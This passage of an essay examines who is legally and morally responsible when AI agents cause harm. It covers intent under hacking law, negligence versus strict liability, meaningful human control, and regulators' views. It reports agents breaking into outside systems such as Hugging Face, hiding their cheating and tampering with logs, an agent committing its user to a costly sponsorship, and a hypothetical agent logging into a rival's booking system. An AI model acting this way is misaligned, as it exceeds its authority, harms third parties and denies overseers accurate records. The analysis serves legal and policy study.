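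The third step is easier to attack. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it leaves the road, but he had control when he chose to drive. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't predict its agents' route to Hugging Face, but it chose to test their hacking skills, reduce their safeguards and rely on a barrier that turned out to be flawed. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) quote the view that these choices made the incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI".

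Deciding to use a system is blameworthy only if the decision was a bad one given what people knew or should have known at the time, so blame again requires foresight. But a person can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will happen. A shopkeeper who stores fireworks beside a heater doesn't know which box will catch fire first, but that doesn't excuse the shopkeeper. Anat Lior similarly argues that AI alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if particular ones aren't.

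In late May, an OpenAI team saw cases of unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. It may therefore be hard to find one employee who knew enough to deserve much blame. The case against the company is stronger, because it had the warning and could have made sure the right people heard it.

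Anthropic's incidents began in April, before any of this was public, and nobody there knew about the open connection. But wrongly assuming a test network is sealed is a fairly ordinary mistake, and Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs would have helped reveal it.

The fourth step also treats moral responsibility and legal liability as the same thing. Matthias concludes that makers and operators can't be morally responsible or liable, but the law often makes people pay for harm they aren't to blame for, as when employers pay for harm their employees cause. A legislature could do the same for AI, so that victims of an accident that was no one's fault would still get compensation.

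That leaves a smaller gap than Matthias described. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its system still does a new kind of harm, nobody may be at fault, and money won't satisfy a victim who wants someone to blame. But we already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. Developers will also find it harder to call this kind of harm new, now that two of them have published reports on it.

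### Meaningful human control

Another response is to prevent the gap by requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, thought that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of such control, and proposed two conditions for it.

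One condition is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in its situation. Suppose a route planner sends lorries past a primary school at three o'clock because that saves two minutes. If it would send them the same way however many children were crossing, it isn't tracking a reason that people care about. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with traditional engineering, where the focus is on how directly a person operates a machine. A system can track human reasons even when nobody is operating it.

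The other condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person who designed or uses the system must have a proper moral understanding of what it does. If nobody at the route planner's company has realised that it ignores schools, the planner fails this condition too.

Having a person approve each step doesn't necessarily satisfy either condition. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a human guarantees little if the system works far faster and at a far larger scale than a person can. At Hugging Face, according to Cohen and colleagues, the agents took about 17,000 actions in less than two days, or roughly one every ten seconds. An engineer could have approved actions at that rate, but she couldn't have understood them.

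OpenAI's test failed on both counts. At least one agent went ahead even though the relevant moral reason, that the system belonged to somebody else, was available to it. Nobody in charge of the test understood what the agents were doing. Anthropic's research model did track that reason once it realised the target was real, but only after it had broken in, and Opus 4.7 didn't track it. No one at Anthropic knew that the tests could reach real companies.

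Meaningful human control makes more sense as a duty than as a condition for responsibility. Developers breach that duty when they let a system run without such control. If control were a condition, the companies wouldn't be responsible because they weren't in control, which would be perverse. Treating control as a duty helps an engineer who is planning a test more than it helps a court, which also has to decide how much care was enough.

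The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons the system must respond to. A shopping agent could follow its user's wishes and still cheat the seller. Whoever designs the agent has to decide which other people's interests it must respect.

### Why laws that require intent fit badly

The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports of what the agents did, they would "read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

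But replacing the agent with an employee also adds a human mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law Amazon relied on against Perplexity, applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time. A human hacker would have known whose servers he was on, and a court could often attribute his knowledge to his employer. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, more than a week after the break-in began. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not turn to this law in its current form.

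Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on such cases, think a prosecution is more plausible. One part of the law covers someone who "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless. They also cite two precedents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court let a claim go ahead against Porsche over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car.

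But the recklessness applies only to the damage. The same clause still requires that the person "intentionally accesses" the computer. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and misjudged how much harm it would do. Porsche meant to send its update. Both intended the access but not the damage, whereas OpenAI didn't mean its agents to access Hugging Face at all.

Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks that repetition changes this. The first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it hadn't known they could do that, but after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that a company that carelessly repeats such a test is reckless or negligent, but it is less convincing about intent. A haulage firm knows that its lorries will eventually injure somebody, but it doesn't intend those injuries.

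A civil case may test some of this. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. According to Liu, the group wants a court order, rather than damages, to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". British lawyers see a similar difficulty with their own 1990 hacking law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

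### Doing without intent, or redefining it

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions and argue that courts should judge what the programs do by objective standards. A court could ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Either way, the people who design, deploy and use the program are responsible for what it does. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

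Defamation is one of their examples. American courts sometimes ask whether a speaker knew that a statement was false, which makes little sense for a chatbot. They could instead ask whether its maker took reasonable steps to stop it from inventing accusations against real people.

A great advantage of this approach is that a court wouldn't need to determine whether a model has goals, which is hard even for researchers who can look inside it. But it isn't obvious what a reasonable standard for a machine would be. A model that learned mostly from older text might see a clock showing the right year and conclude that it was in a simulation. No sensible person would make that mistake, but it is fairly natural for such a model, and a developer could anticipate it. A court would therefore do better to ask what a reasonable developer would expect of its model than what a reasonable person would have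 done in the model's place.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay keep the idea of intent but define it by what a system does. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, explain their proposal. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

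- how far what it did went beyond what a person told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard it is to explain or reconstruct what it did
- where people were using it, especially if the setting was risky or the users vulnerable

OpenAI's agents would score highly on the first two factors, since they went far beyond their instructions and kept going for days. A court using these factors might well call the break-in intentional.

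The court would then have to decide whose intention it was. Gervais and Nay describe the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target", so the intention must belong to a developer, a user or someone in between, and the five factors don't identify which. This may be tolerable in a civil case about money, but in a criminal case a court could convict a company of intending something that everyone in it wanted to prevent. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems better here, because a court that finds a company careless is describing something its people did.

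### Negligence or strict liability?

When harm is unintended, the choice is mainly between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay however careful it was.

A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 makes the difference easier to see. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

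B < P × L

where B is what the precaution would cost, P is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and L is how large the harm would be. Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test that has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of damage to outsiders.

1. For $20,000, it could have engineers check every connection first, which would reduce the chance to 0.4%.
2. The check lowers the expected damage by 0.006 × $5 million = $30,000. That is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent.
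3. If the developer does the check and the damage happens anyway, it owes nothing under negligence. The remaining expected damage, 0.004 × $5 million = $20,000, falls on outsiders.
4. Under strict liability, the developer bears that $20,000 as well. If the test is worth only $15,000 to it after paying for the check, it will cancel the test.

Either rule gives the developer a reason to do the check, but only strict liability makes it consider whether the test is worth running. That is an argument for strict liability when a company is choosing how many risky experiments to run, provided it can afford to pay for the damage. But strict liability might also lead developers to cancel tests that would have made a model safer, because they aren't paid for the benefits to everyone else.

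Negligence also requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been. This is hard to establish for AI agents because few customs exist yet and the developer holds most of the evidence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American law usually applies strict liability to defective products and negligence to services, and software resembles both. They think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. A business that uses one could then be liable for choosing it carelessly (negligent selection) or failing to watch it (negligent supervision).

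One way to choose between the parties is to put the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That is often the developer, because users can't easily find or fix a defect in a model. Developers object that they can't know what customers will use an agent for. Gabison and Xian suggest that the two sides could divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable to begin with. But a contract won't help an injured stranger if the party that ends up liable can't pay.

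Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, put the idea more broadly as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he is planning a bill to make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks, and that his call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

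### Who chose the harmful step?

The July intrusions are easy cases in one respect, since each company both developed and used its models. When a customer sets the task, a court has to divide responsibility between the customer and the developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, objects that Lior's point about foreseeable classes of harm doesn't help much with this, because it establishes that somebody had a duty to be careful but not how to divide the fault.

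Yao would decide responsibility by looking at who planned what, and distinguishes three situations. In the first, a person controls every step, so the system is a tool and ordinary product liability law applies. In the second, joint planning, either the person sets an aim and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In the third, "autonomous drift", the agent changes its own intermediate goals, or takes steps that nobody has checked, without asking the user to confirm.

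Yao addresses drift with strict product liability, which falls on the developer, and with an old rule about employees. If a delivery driver makes a small detour to buy lunch and hits someone, his employer pays. If he drives to the seaside for the day, which lawyers call a "frolic", the employer usually doesn't. By analogy, a user shouldn't pay when her agent has abandoned the task she gave it.

A real case shows how hard it can be to tell a detour from a frolic. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Sponsorship is one way into such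 an event, so the agent was arguably still doing its job. Yao treats this as joint planning and asks whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman and the agent shared, or a route the agent picked and never showed him.

The evidence would come from the log of what the user and the agent said and did. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have to make agents check their limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm steps with the user and keep proper records. These requirements are sensible, but the log can be unreliable. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide their cheating and tried to interfere with the logs. Someone other than the agent, and preferably other than the developer, needs to keep the log.

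### A harmless request and a harmful method

Suppose the manager of a small hotel asks an agent to find out what the other hotels in town will charge next weekend. Most prices are on public websites, but one rival's site is slow, and the agent discovers that the rival's booking system still uses its default password. It logs in and copies everything, which crashes the system, and the rival loses $30,000 in bookings. The manager sees only a list of prices. The agent was not trying to harm the rival. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes, an agent may exceed its authority simply by pursuing the goal it was given.

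| Approach | Does the manager's hotel pay? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | no, since she never intended the login | probably not, for the same reason |
| Negligence | only if she was careless, for example by ignoring a warning | yes, if reasonable precautions would have stopped the login |
| Strict product liability | no | yes, if the agent was defective |
| Treating the agent like a human employee | yes, because it was trying to do its job | only if the developer was careless too |
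| Asking who chose the harmful step | probably not | probably |

The rival might still find it hard to collect. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases, and sometimes in negligence cases. Ohm's proposal wouldn't help either, because nobody was hurt and a hotel isn't critical infrastructure.

The last two rows of the table conflict over who should pay. If a human assistant had logged in to get the prices, the manager's hotel would probably have to pay, and by Ayres and Balkin's principle it shouldn't owe less because it used software. But an employer can choose her assistant, train him and notice over the months that he cuts corners. The manager can do very little of this with an agent she subscribed to last week, while the developer could have trained it not to log in to strangers' systems, or made it ask first. That is a reason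 to make the developer pay most of the compensation. The hotel still benefits from the agent's work, though, and if mistakes never cost it anything, the manager would have no reason to pick a careful agent over a ruthless one.

Small changes to the story would shift the responsibility. If the agent had told her about the password and she had agreed to the login, the choice would be hers, and even the hacking law would apply to her. But if that was the fortieth request of the afternoon and she clicked "yes" without reading it, as users of coding agents tend to, the click would be much weaker evidence that she chose the login. If she had told the agent to get the prices however it could, she would have invited some rule-breaking without choosing any particular kind.

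### What officials and courts say

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on September 25 that he would resist the idea that AI agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his view that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He also claimed that the records of many such incidents show that people had told the agents to do what they did.

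That is only partly true of the July intrusions. Anthropic told its models to break into a network, and OpenAI told its agents to exploit software, but neither company told them to attack a real business. A hammer doesn't choose what it hits, so the comparison is imperfect, but Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The companies set the tasks and the conditions whether or not the agents chose the targets.

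Ferguson's agency may also have an easier job than a prosecutor, because it can act against practices that cause people substantial harm they couldn't have avoided, without proving that anyone intended the harm. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the agency has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when it penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing program that could produce fake reviews. That objection is compatible with the investigation, because Rytr's customers would have posted the reviews, while OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models.

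In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's website chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. The case was a small consumer dispute and doesn't bind American courts, but it shows that a company can be liable for a system that only answers questions.

California has gone further with AB 316, a law signed in October 2025. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that the law is narrow. It doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. In a California court, neither the hotel manager nor the developer could avoid liability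 by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but either could still argue that the other should pay.
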